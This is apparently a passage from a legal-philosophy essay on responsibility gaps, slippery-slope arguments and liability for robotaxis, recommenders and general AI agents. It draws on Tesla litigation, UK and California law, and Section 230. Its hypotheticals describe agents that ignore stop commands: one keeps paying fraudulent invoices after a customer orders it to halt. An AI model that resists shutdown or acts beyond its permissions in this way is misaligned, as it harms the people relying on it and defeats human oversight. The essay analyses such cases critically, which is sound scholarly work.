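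**Tolerance of small changes.** Voters and journalists pay little attention to small changes, and even less to the sixth or seventh in a series. Volokh's example is a ban on one rare type of rifle, which most people would not strongly support or oppose. They tend to leave such matters to institutions they trust, and someone who fights every minor step risks looking like an extremist. A company could exploit this with an agent that at first only drafts payments, then makes payments under $50, then under $500, and eventually has no limit, with each update too small to warrant a parliamentary hearing.

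This may be the most realistic of the four accounts of how people come to live with agents that nobody controls. It also depends least on robotaxis, because the series of updates starts from a chatbot or a payment tool and would proceed in much the same way even if every robotaxi company paid for every crash.

Volokh also describes slopes of political power, in which the first decision creates or strengthens a group that wants the second. Legal marijuana sales, for example, would create an industry with money to lobby for the right to advertise. Companies that profited from an immunity for robotaxis could spend some of that money lobbying for an immunity for agents, and those that also built agents would have an obvious reason to do so.

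These mechanisms depend on particular patterns of preference or inattention. Volokh himself says that slippery slopes are unlikely where voters are well informed and the people at each extreme prefer the compromise to the opposite extreme. Suppose 30 percent want no robotaxis, 40 percent want robotaxis but no uncontrollable agents, and 30 percent want both. The middle group can vote with the enthusiasts to allow robotaxis, and then with the opponents to block the agents. Anyone who uses the normalization argument has to explain why the middle group would fail to block them, and the explanation will differ for each mechanism.

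### Objections to slope arguments in general

Enoch (2001), in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, argues that the logic of slope arguments implies that nobody should use them. Slope arguments work only because people are bad at keeping to distinctions they can see clearly. But the line between good and bad slope arguments is also such a distinction, so people will be bad at keeping to it too. If philosophers use a good slope argument, others will later use bad ones and block harmless policies.

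But his argument also rests on a prediction that people who use good slope arguments will slide into using bad ones, and that prediction needs evidence. The limited evidence available seems to go against him. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford found in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (2011) that people find a slope argument more convincing when its beginning and end are more alike, and that similarity does affect how people classify cases. If so, people are responding to something that makes a slide more likely, rather than just fearing any slope someone describes.

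Jefferson is less sure that this settles the matter, because people disagree about which cases are similar, particularly in ethics. Some opponents of gay marriage predicted that it would lead to marriage between species. They may have sincerely thought the two cases were alike and failed to see that almost everyone else disagreed. Someone who sees all autonomous software as one kind of thing could make the same mistake about robotaxis and general agents.

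She also argues that the more alike two cases seem, the more plausible it is that acceptance spreads from one to the other, but the stranger it is to approve of one and condemn the other. People who find it obvious that acceptance would spread from robotaxis to agents may already think it wrong to leave robotaxi harms unanswered. If so, they should defend that view directly. The normalization argument adds something only for people who think a robotaxi gap is acceptable in itself, and they probably don't see the two cases as very similar. They have more reason to worry about lowered costs and lobbying, which can carry over from one case to another even when nobody confuses the two.

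Jefferson discusses Thomas Douglas's argument that if later generations come to accept something, this is some evidence that it is acceptable. They may have learned something from living with robotaxis and early agents. This is a fair point about changes that people can reverse once they notice a mistake, but it is less reassuring about a release that could kill the people who would notice the mistake.

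### The break-even probability

Suppose, with invented numbers, that accepting a gap saves 50,000 lives because safer cars reach the roads sooner, and that the feared outcome is the death of all 8 billion people. Let *p* be the amount by which acceptance raises the probability of that outcome. The expected loss is 8 billion times *p*, which equals the benefit when

*p* = 50,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000625

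or about 6 in a million. If acceptance raises the probability by more than this, it costs more lives in expectation than it saves.

The result depends heavily on how many people an uncontrollable agent would kill. If it would kill 10 million, the break-even rise in probability is 0.5 percentage points. If it would kill 100,000, the break-even rise is 50 percentage points. If it would kill 10,000, no rise can cancel the benefit, because even a change from impossible to certain would kill fewer people than acceptance saves. In practice, the normalization argument therefore applies only to catastrophes. An agent that wipes databases or crashes a regional hospital network would be a serious matter, but fear of it would not justify giving up 50,000 lives.

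The 50,000 should also include only lives that would not be saved without accepting the gap, which may exclude most of the lives that robotaxis save. If only 5,000 of the 50,000 depended on leaving the compensation gap open, the break-even rise in the risk of human extinction would fall to about 0.6 in a million.

The threshold of six in a million sounds low, and some estimates for the premises exceed it. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that acceptance changes the law in a relevant way, a 1 in 10 chance that this change leads to the release of a general agent that would otherwise have stayed in the laboratory, a 1 in 10 chance that the agent is uncontrollable, and a 1 in 100 chance that such an agent kills everyone. The product is 10 in a million, or 80,000 expected deaths, which counts against acceptance. But nobody knows any of the four estimates to within a factor of two, and halving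 just one lowers the product to 5 in a million, or 40,000 expected deaths, which favors acceptance.

Nor is anyone likely to find out, because a rise of 6.25 in a million is one additional catastrophe in 160,000 histories. Waymo had hundreds of millions of miles of driving to learn from, but there are only about 200 countries, they copy one another's laws, and a global catastrophe would happen to all of them at once. The threshold is also so small that the calculation proves too much. With 8 billion lives at stake, almost any policy that someone can link to extinction through a story of several steps will look unacceptable, including many that nobody would seriously consider giving up.

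One response is to argue from precaution instead of multiplying the premises' probabilities. Under the precautionary principle, as *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) roughly states it, decision makers should in some circumstances concentrate on avoiding catastrophe, even when taking the risk could bring substantial benefits. Fumagalli (2025), in *A novel type of precautionary argument for situations of severe uncertainty*, combines this kind of reasoning with slope arguments and defends the combination against several standard objections. A precautionary argument does not need an exact probability, but it must identify the cautious choice. That choice is unclear here because refusing to accept responsibility gaps could also raise the risk.

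This might happen in at least two ways. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that if one country imposes strict rules on its own, development may move to countries with weaker oversight. A firm that moved because of robotaxi liability might well build its general agents in the new country too. The paper also observes that failures of AI systems can undermine public support for further deployment. Visible, unresolved harm from robotaxis might therefore make people angrier and less willing to trust a general agent, in which case acceptance would produce a backlash instead of the habit that the normalization argument predicts.

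Suppose habit adds 8 in a million to the risk of extinction if a country accepts the gap, while relocation adds 10 in a million if it refuses. Acceptance then lowers the risk by 2 in a million, which saves 16,000 lives in expectation on top of the 50,000 it saves directly. If the two figures are swapped, acceptance raises the risk by 2 in a million. That increase is still below the break-even point, but it counts against acceptance. No existing evidence could distinguish these two cases.

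Whether acceptance eases or hinders deployment is simpler to judge for a particular policy than for acceptance in general. If a compensation scheme that charges dangerous operators more were extended to general agents, it would give their developers a reason to prevent harm. Extending a legal immunity to these agents would remove one of the costs that might have kept an uncontrollable one off the market. The normalization argument therefore gives much better grounds for opposing immunity than for insisting that an engineer take the blame for every crash.

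## Whether reckless deployment can fall inside a gap

People can accept a responsibility gap for robotaxis without excusing a company that releases an uncontrollable agent. When a well-tested car makes a mistake that nobody could have foreseen, there may be no one to blame. But a company that releases an agent it knows nobody can control is reckless, and so it is to blame for the harm. This difference is a reason to doubt the normalization argument, which relies on the assumption that what people accept about robotaxis could later cover such a release.

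### The negligent engineer

The premise behind this objection comes from Königs (2022), *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*. He defines a responsibility gap as existing only if the system's autonomy makes blame unjust, rather than something else, such as an outside force that controlled the people involved. Some philosophers also require that people want someone to blame, but Königs treats this as optional.

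Königs then imagines an engineer who designs, programs and operates a self-driving car or a drone on her own, so nobody else shares the blame. Once she sends it off, she cannot control it or predict precisely what it will do. She has not tried to work out what could go wrong or to reduce the danger. The vehicle makes a mistake and injures bystanders. He thinks we would hold her responsible, because she should have done more to foresee and limit the harm. The case against her would be stronger if she had known the risk was high and sent the vehicle anyway, and stronger still if she had wanted it to hurt people.

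Because of such cases, Königs limits gaps to harm that did not come from carelessness or malice, and he calls this limit the "plausibility constraint". Matthias treats the maker's lack of control over a learning machine as an excuse, but in Königs's example it is part of the case against the engineer, because someone who cannot steer a vehicle after launch has all the more reason to take precautions beforehand.

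Given this constraint, people who believe in gaps need an example of conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is blameless with an autonomous one. Careless conduct doesn't qualify because it is blameworthy with both, and careful conduct seems to be blameless with both. Königs claims only that nobody has specified such an example, not that none exists.

An uncontrollable general agent is a worse case than the engineer's vehicle. Suppose a developer's own tests show that the agent sometimes keeps working after its operators tell it to stop, and the developer releases it with access to customers' bank accounts. The developer is aware of the danger, which the negligent engineer may not have been. This awareness matters because philosophers disagree about whether negligence deserves blame. Königs notes that Danaher, who would welcome some gaps, has denied that mere negligence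 is enough for retributive blame. Some others think that people who never noticed a risk may be blameless. A developer who released the agent after reading the test results cannot claim not to have noticed the risk.

So the logical version of the normalization argument fails at its first step. The argument starts with the inference that nobody is to blame because nobody controlled the car, then extends it to the agent. On Königs's view, that inference is already invalid for the car.

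The causal version is harder to refute this way. Königs explicitly discusses the blame, payment and punishment that people may *justly* face, as opposed to what they actually face. That is enough to show, as he intends, that gaps would not excuse carelessness. The normalization argument, however, is a prediction about what courts, voters and companies will do. If nobody sues a reckless developer, it can escape being held responsible even though there is no responsibility gap.

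Königs also simplifies by having one engineer do everything. In a company, a tester may know how often the agent ignores a stop command, a manager may know only the launch date, and an executive may have read a one-page summary. The customer who hands over the passwords may know nothing about the tests. Each can say that someone else had all the relevant information. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces an "abundance" of responsibility instead of a gap, since many people share it. That may describe the company better, but it doesn't much help a victim who can't get any of those people to answer for the harm.

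### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, go further than Königs and deny that there are any responsibility gaps. They say that some harms are blameless and that the blame for the rest is indirect and belongs to designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators.

In a later article, *Artificial agents* (2024), Veluwenkamp and Hindriks explain indirect blame with the example of a drunk driver. He may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but he is to blame because he could have prevented the crash while he was still sober. The person to blame can also be someone other than the one who did the harm, as when a saboteur tampers with another person's car. A self-driving car that injures someone may be a similar case, with a negligent engineer in place of the saboteur. They contrast the drunk driver with a sober one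 who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. If she was not careless, she is not to blame, however terrible the accident.

The same article contains an argument that responsibility gaps are impossible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what an artificial agent did, but nobody can blame any human for it. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it. But nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So it must be possible to assign the blame, which contradicts the definition.

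The second step is open to doubt, since a bankrupt man seems to have a reason to repay his friend even though he can't. In any case, the argument does not affect Königs's definition, which requires only that blaming anyone would be unjust. He would apply the term "gap" to what its proponents would call a blameless accident. Both views imply that a developer cannot escape blame for careless conduct by pointing to the machine's autonomy.

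They think the real problem is a "control gap", which an agent has when its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have, or at least imitate. They use "moral control" to mean the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A robotaxi can't understand why it is wrong to run over a child, but it has to brake as if it could. In practice, an agent has a control gap if it exposes other people to a risk that is morally unacceptable for an agent of its kind. They add that the acceptable level of risk may well be lower for machines than for humans, so a car that drives slightly better than the average person might still have a control gap.

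The control gap is a more useful concept for deciding what to release, because it can exist before anyone gets hurt. An agent that cannot reliably obey a stop command has the gap on the day its developer finishes building it, even if a year passes without an accident. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say the people who build, deploy and regulate such machines have a duty to make sure there are no control gaps. Where nobody recognises that duty, there is an obligation gap, even if a court could later find someone to blame.

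They list four ways to meet the duty. The machine could become a genuine moral agent, though no developer can count on that. Its operators could understand and influence it well enough to step in when it goes wrong. Engineers could add safety barriers, such as a fixed limit on how much money it can spend. Or regulators could restrict where it works, as when drones have to keep their distance from built-up areas. A robotaxi's service area is a similar restriction. A general agent is harder to restrict this way, since much of its value comes from working across many tasks and websites, but a spending limit would work as well for it as for any other system.

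If the question is about control, accepting a robotaxi sets no precedent for accepting an uncontrollable agent, because passengers and regulators have accepted a car whose risk they judge tolerable, while the agent's risk is intolerable by definition. Anyone who still predicts that accepting robotaxis will lead to accepting uncontrollable agents has to argue that people's idea of a tolerable risk will change.

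Some writers fear that companies will use responsibility gaps as a loophole. A Council of Europe study warned that large technology companies could benefit from automated platforms while escaping the burdens. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the loophole does not exist, because anyone who arranges for a machine to do wrong in order to avoid blame is indirectly to blame for it. This reply works against a developer who deliberately tries to avoid blame, but it doesn't help much with one who sincerely thinks the risk is acceptable because every competitor takes the same risk.

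Veluwenkamp has since given more weight to the difficulty of finding the right person. In his 2025 article *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, he calls this difficulty an epistemic responsibility gap and distinguishes it from control misalignments, or faults in how control is distributed, which identifying a culprit would not correct.

The revision weakens the objection to the normalization argument, though he does not present it that way. A reckless release cannot fall inside a responsibility gap in Königs's sense, but it can easily fall inside an epistemic one. If an agent acts on a customer's vague instruction, using one company's model and another company's payment software, investigators may be sure that somebody was reckless without ever establishing who. For the victim, this may be no different from a case where nobody was to blame.

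### Custom and the standard of care

Königs's engineer is an easy case because she took no precautions. Most developers take some, and it is harder to judge whether they took enough. Königs writes of "reasonable care", and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write of acceptable risk, but neither phrase specifies how many weeks of testing a general agent needs.

A developer's conduct is negligent if it falls below the standard of care, a level of precaution that judges and juries set partly by looking at what others in the same trade do. Suppose five companies build general agents, and each tests a new one for six months and holds it back until it obeys every stop command. A company that released its agent after six weeks, with known failures, would look reckless. Now suppose one company does this without being penalized, the others follow to keep up, and after a few years all five release after six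 weeks. A jury may then hear from five companies' engineers that six weeks is normal. Everyone still agrees that careless developers are to blame, but fewer developers count as careless, so more of the harm looks like bad luck.

Königs could answer that this confuses morality with common practice. If six weeks was reckless when one company did it, then all five are reckless now, and the gap has not grown. That seems right, though incomplete. Common practice can affect what an individual engineer could reasonably have known, but it does not make the agent safer. But the people who decide lawsuits and write regulations need some way to judge what is reasonable in a field that few of them understand, and the obvious way is to look at what the experts do.

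American law has a rule for this problem, and its best-known statement is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges up the coast from Virginia. At about midnight on March 8 they passed the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, though they could have taken shelter there. A gale rose the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey.

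That evening the weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of winds becoming "fresh to strong", but neither tug had a proper radio receiver. Four other tows had already put in at the Breakwater, partly because of a milder forecast that morning. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have put in too if he had received a report like the evening one. The trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy for lack of radios, and the appeals court agreed.

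Tug companies did not generally supply radios and relied on crews to bring their own. Judge Learned Hand did not think this excused them. He granted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but said a whole trade may be too slow to adopt "new and available devices". Courts must make the final decision, he wrote, because some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

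Later courts have applied the rule well beyond tugs. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington State held eye doctors to a higher standard than their profession's own, which did not require routine glaucoma pressure tests for patients under 40. In 2002 a federal court described industry custom as only some evidence of what is reasonable, since an entire industry may be negligent.

So the five companies cannot make six weeks of testing reasonable by all doing it, and this seriously limits the idea that loosening practice enlarges the gap. But custom is still evidence, and Hand thought it was usually right. Another federal court said in 1996 that judges should have a good reason before finding that a whole trade has lagged.

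The tug case was also unusually favourable to the cargo owners. The missing precaution was a device that anyone could buy, and its benefit was easy to explain. If nobody knows how to make a general agent reliably obey a stop command, the only available precaution may be to keep it off the market, and a jury may hesitate to say that reasonable care required a company not to sell its main product. Hand could also point to the four tows that took shelter, and he remarked that courts seldom have such good evidence of what impartial experts would have done. If all five companies release their agents, a court will have no comparable evidence. The court also ruled four years after the barges sank, and a delay that was acceptable for lost coal would not be acceptable for catastrophic harm.

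### Claiming a gap that isn't there

A company can also benefit by persuading people that a responsibility gap exists when it does not. Rubel, Pham and Castro (2019) call this kind of evasion agency laundering in *Agency Laundering and Algorithmic Decision Systems*. Their book chapter *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* describes it as "obfuscating one's moral responsibility by enlisting a technology or process" to act in one's place. The company makes its own decision look as if it came from the machine, much as a criminal makes stolen money look as if it came from an honest business.

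One of their examples is Facebook's advertising system. In September 2017 reporters found that it let advertisers aim their ads at "Jew haters". Software had built the category from what users had typed into their profiles, so probably no employee had approved or even seen it. If Facebook had said only that the algorithm did it, that would have been true in a narrow sense but misleading about responsibility. Facebook had chosen to let software create categories from whatever people typed, and to offer them to advertisers without anyone checking them. It was responsible for those choices, and it could easily have guessed that some users would type something vile.

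Königs's constraint offers little protection against a company that launders its agency, because such a company claims to have met it. The company says that it took all reasonable care and that the machine then did something nobody could have foreseen. If the public believes this, nobody demands an explanation, the victims may go uncompensated, and the company has little reason to do better next time. A real gap that society had decided to leave open would have the same effects.

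The normalization argument is more plausible when it relies on laundering than when it relies on the logical slope. If robotaxi companies have said for years, mostly truthfully, that no one could have foreseen a particular crash, people will have learned to believe that explanation. A company whose agent has just emptied a pension fund can then offer the same explanation, and few outsiders will be able to check it. But companies used committees and consultants to avoid blame long before there were robotaxis, so real gaps may not make avoiding it much easier.

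The bioethicist who proposed an "answerability chain" in Undark similarly worries that granting AI agents even limited personhood could formalise "responsibility laundering", because the owner could say "It wasn't me" and point to another legal person. Ordinary laundering fails once someone examines the company's choices, but a law that made the agent answerable in its owner's place would protect the owner even then.

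### One release, two standards

In a hypothetical case, a company has built an agent that orders supplies and pays invoices for small businesses. Its testers run 2,000 trial assignments and send a stop command partway through each one. The agent fails to stop in 12 of them, or 0.6 percent. The engineers think they could fix the problem in four months. The managers read the results, decide to release the agent without waiting, and mention in the manual that stop commands may occasionally fail. In the second week after release, a customer notices the agent paying a fraudulent invoice and tells it to stop. It pays 40 more, and the business goes bankrupt.

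Under a strict standard, a developer may not give an agent access to bank accounts until the agent has obeyed every stop command in a trial of that size. The managers knew their agent had not, and released it anyway. On Königs's view, they were reckless and there is no responsibility gap. On Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's view, the agent had a control gap from the start, and the company was already failing in its duty before the customer lost any money.

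Now suppose the company's competitors all release similar agents with failure rates of up to 1 percent. The company's lawyer can say that its agent was safer than most, that the manual disclosed the problem, and that nobody could have predicted this failure on this invoice. If the court accepts that the company met the standard of care, the bankruptcy looks like a blameless accident, even though the managers did and knew exactly the same things as before. Someone who accepts responsibility gaps for robotaxis may then feel bound to accept one here.

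The lawyer's last point is weaker than it sounds. If customers send 5,000 stop commands a day, a failure rate of 0.6 percent means about 30 daily failures. The managers could be nearly certain that some business would suffer, even if they could not have known which one, and a manual that calls this "occasional" is close to laundering. The customer's lawyer could also cite *The T.J. Hooper* and argue that a working stop command was an available device because the company could have built it with four months' work. That argument would be much easier to win if even one competitor had held its agent back until the command worked, as the four tows in that case had put in at the Delaware Breakwater.

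## What the law did about vehicles, recommenders and agents

Courts and legislatures have dealt for years with cars that steer themselves and feeds that choose what people watch, so we can check the normalization argument against their record. If the argument's second premise is right, statutes and verdicts should show the effects of tolerated gaps, and if its third is right, some of those effects should also appear in the rules for general agents. The record is mostly American and British, and some of the most important cases are still on appeal.

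### Autopilot in front of a jury

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

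In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal accident involving Autopilot. It ordered the company to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. According to Insurance Journal, this was the first verdict from a federal jury in such a case. The driver, McGee, had already settled with the victims.

Tesla said that McGee alone was responsible, and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". This is the pattern that Elish described, in which the nearest human absorbs the blame. The jury accepted only part of Tesla's argument. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* reports that the plaintiffs thought Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and built a better system for checking that they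 were paying attention. Tesla made its choices on both matters long before McGee dropped his phone. The case therefore resembles Königs's example of the negligent engineer, except that the jury could blame the company without identifying a particular engineer.

The verdict is better evidence against the first premise than against the second. The Key Largo case left hardly any responsibility gap to accept, since a driver was supposed to be in control and a company had designed the system he relied on. The verdict does show that a company's early run of favourable results may not last. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) counted about a dozen cases across the country that raised questions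 about Tesla's claims for its technology.

The victims in Key Largo were bystanders, which greatly affected how much Tesla owed. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and in most states a driver whom a jury finds 67 percent at fault collects nothing. If McGee had hit an empty truck and died, and his family had persuaded the same jury of the same design defects, Tesla would have owed them nothing in most states for its 33 percent share of the fault. This leaves a compensation gap for the people these crashes kill most often, though some readers will think the result fair to a man who was looking for his phone. The gap comes from an old rule about shared fault that has nothing to do with machines acting on their own.

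In another Florida case, the widow of a Model 3 driver who died in a 2019 crash also sought punitive damages from Tesla. *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* (Capriel, 2025) reports that a state appeals court refused them in February 2025 because she had not shown that Tesla likely knew its self-driving feature would cause death or great bodily injury. Six months later, the Miami jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages over another 2019 crash in Florida. The two decisions do not contradict each other, because the cases were at different stages and involved different evidence. Together they suggest that the harshest penalties depend on proof that the company knew of the danger. Königs would also locate the worst kind of fault in that knowledge.

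### The appeal and the settlements

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On July 9 the attorneys general of those states asked the court to throw out the judgment. If it doesn't, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the net compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If "net" means Tesla's own share, the limit would be about $128 million, and the total award would fall from $243 million to about $170 million. They argue mainly that excessive punitive damages deter innovation that benefits society.

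Business groups filed a brief on the same day. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) summarises their position and lists the appeal as pending. They object to the size of the award and to an expansion of product liability law that would impose a "duty to adopt non-standard automotive features". The second objection resembles the argument the tug owners lost in *The T.J. Hooper*. If the court agreed with it, a carmaker could defend a weak attention monitor by pointing out that other carmakers' monitors were no better.

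The cover of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief lists NetChoice, a trade association made up largely of internet companies, among the groups behind it. Many of NetChoice's members do not build cars, but they have an interest in whether a company must adopt precautions that its competitors have not. NetChoice's involvement is modest evidence for the third premise, because it suggests that at least some people in the technology business expect a rule about Autopilot to matter to other products.

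Tesla's supporters have also sought legislation. A Florida Senate bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee on March 13, 2026, but its sponsor can file it again. Electrek reports that a lobbying firm had recently begun working for Tesla on liability for driver-assistance systems. These efforts are an early stage of Volokh's slope of political power, and they have not yet produced a law.

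Most of these disputes never reach a jury. In June 2026, Tesla settled with the family of Johna Story, a 71-year-old woman killed in Arizona in 2023 by a Model Y using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system. She had stepped out of her car to direct traffic around a collision. Engadget's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* notes that hers was the first reported pedestrian death involving the system.

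Tesla later settled a California case over a February 2023 crash in which a Model S hit a parked fire truck at roughly 70 miles an hour, killing the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez. The judge had ruled that the name "Autopilot" was "plausibly misleading", so a trial would have examined years of public statements by Elon Musk, the company's chief executive. Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* concludes that the company pays to keep juries away from that question. This may be right, though companies also settle to save money and avoid risk. A confidential settlement gives the family some compensation, but nobody else learns from it whether the company was at fault or what it ought to change.

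Some results have favored Tesla. Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, broke up a class action by customers who said Tesla had misled them about what its cars could do. Each customer can presumably still sue, but few people will hire a lawyer over the price of a software option.

### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Tesla wanted to blame the driver, but a driverless car has none, so for some years nobody in California got a ticket when such a car broke traffic law. According to a Los Angeles Times story in the Miami Herald (2026), driverless cars had "gotten away with it", unlike cars with human drivers.

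This was a small culpability gap that people knowingly left open. It nearly passes Himmelreich's test, since a human who made the same illegal turn would have had to answer for it. But the gap arose because traffic rules assumed a driver, not because the car's autonomy made it unjust to penalise the operator.

The state took 21 months to close the gap after the governor signed Assemblymember Phil Ting's bill in September 2024 (Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting, *Public Safety To Improve When Autonomous Vehicles Operate On CA Streets*, 2024). Since the new procedure started on July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees an apparent violation may issue a notice to the manufacturer (California DMV, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The department then investigates and decides what needs fixing. If the manufacturer cannot fix it, the department may restrict,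 suspend or revoke its permit, according to The Washington Times (2026). Losing a permit would matter far more to a company with hundreds of cars than a fine for a single violation.

Britain made rules for self-driving cars before they were in ordinary use. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated vehicles* provisions of 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay for the damage, and the victim does not have to show that anyone was careless. This closes most of the compensation gap but does not address who is to blame.

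The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with the obligation gap. A minister must authorise a vehicle before it counts as automated, and may do so only if satisfied that it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, in specified places and circumstances. The safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers", which is stricter than Waymo's benchmark of the average driver.

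Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times, recorded in a public register. This entity, likely to be a company in practice, must be of good repute and have sound finances. It has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle still passes the test. If the vehicle commits even one traffic infraction, the minister has grounds to suspend the authorisation. For journeys with no one in charge on board, the Act provides for licensed operators with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems.

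The same UK Act is the clearest case so far of a legislature deliberately accepting a responsibility gap. It grants an immunity to the "user-in-charge", the person in the driving seat while an authorised feature is driving, who commits no offence if the car speeds or jumps a light. The immunity applies only to offences arising from how the car is driven, so it does not cover being unfit to drive, leaving the car illegally parked or failing to pay a toll. It also ends if the person deliberately tampers with the equipment so that the feature runs where it is not authorised.

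The Act's most careful provisions cover the moment when the car hands back control. The car must issue a "transition demand" and give the person enough time to prepare and take over. A person who has not taken over by the end of that period loses the immunity. But the car must also cope safely with this failure, and if it does not, the person remains immune for the consequences. A driver who freezes is therefore not automatically blamed for the car's own failure. This deals quite precisely with the worry Crootof raised about steering wheels in autonomous cars.

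These rules would not have helped McGee. The Act counts a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, and Autopilot depends on a driver doing that. Britain therefore excuses people only after deciding that they are not needed, a requirement close to Danaher's conditions for delegating a choice.

Anyone who fears that acceptance spreads could argue that people will remember the immunity and forget its conditions, as they do with other permissions. There is little evidence yet of what habits the immunity will form, because hardly anyone has had occasion to use it. The government plans to implement the Act in 2027, according to the UK government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*. The part on permits for passenger services came into force in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and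 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*.

### Thirty years of immunity for recommenders

Recommenders offer a much longer and less reassuring test. In 1996 the US Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posted. If someone wrote a libel on a message board, the victim could sue the writer but not the board. Congress wanted services to be able to moderate what people posted without becoming liable for all of it.

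Software that selects and ranks posts for each user came after Section 230, and the immunity covered it without a new vote in Congress. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected the company against a claim that its algorithms had helped Hamas reach sympathetic users. In 2023 the Supreme Court decided a similar case about YouTube, *Gonzalez v. Google*, without ruling on the immunity. A family who believed that a feed had harmed their child could sue the people who made the videos, but would struggle to sue the company whose software had selected those videos.

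The extension of Section 230 to recommenders is the closest match in the legal record to what the third premise predicts. Legislators accepted a compensation gap for passive hosting, a simple technology. Courts then extended the gap to active selection, a more powerful technology that legislators had not considered, by reading the statute broadly. The match is only partial because Section 230 protects companies from liability for what other people say, and was never based on the idea that a machine had acted on its own.

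The immunity began to narrow when plaintiffs sued over companies' own conduct instead of users' posts. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl had died after trying a "blackout challenge" that TikTok's software recommended to her. Another appeals court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it. Other plaintiffs challenged how companies had designed their products or what they had told the public about safety. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury returned a $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube, and New Mexico won a $375 million verdict against Meta.

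These verdicts show that, even after thirty years of immunity, people had not come to regard the harm as nobody's fault. Jurors blamed the companies once a case reached them, but the immunity had kept such cases away from jurors while recommenders spread to most of the population. A responsibility gap can therefore last because of a procedural barrier even if public attitudes hardly change, which fits the view that the second premise is about institutions more than habits of mind.

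Section 230 would be hard to extend much further because its wording covers information that someone else provided, and a general agent writes its own messages. During the argument in *Gonzalez*, Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that software that generates content goes beyond selecting it and would not be protected. Paying a fraudulent invoice is even further from publishing, since it is not speech in any ordinary sense. A developer might still claim protection where its agent merely passes on a web page that someone else wrote.

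### What the law says about agents

California Civil Code section 1714.46, the most direct rule on agents, counts against the normalization argument. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule came from AB 316 and took effect on January 1, 2026.

California's definition of artificial intelligence covers any machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. This includes robotaxis, recommenders and general agents with payment accounts. The state therefore has one rule for all of them, which withholds an excuse instead of granting one.

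*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) cites cases in which "AI has coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide", rather than incidents with cars. The bill looks more like a backlash against visible harm than a habit of tolerating it. One statute in one state is weak evidence, and California is more inclined to regulate technology than most states. But California is also where driverless cars broke traffic law for years without getting tickets. If that experience had made lawmakers readier to excuse autonomous machines in general, the effect should have appeared there.

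The California Legislature's *California § 1714.46* (2025) does less than its sponsor's announcement might suggest. It does not make anyone liable, so the victim still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other wrong. It also lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and it still allows evidence about how fault should be divided among the parties.

Matthias found two excuses for the maker of a learning machine, lack of control and lack of knowledge. California has abolished the first but kept the second. In the earlier example of an agent that ignored a stop command and went on paying fraudulent invoices, the company could no longer tell a jury that the agent did it by itself. It could still say that nobody could have foreseen this failure on this invoice. Test results would make that hard to believe, but a company that had run no tests might sound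 more convincing. This gives developers a reason not to test, unless the courts treat the absence of testing as negligence in itself.

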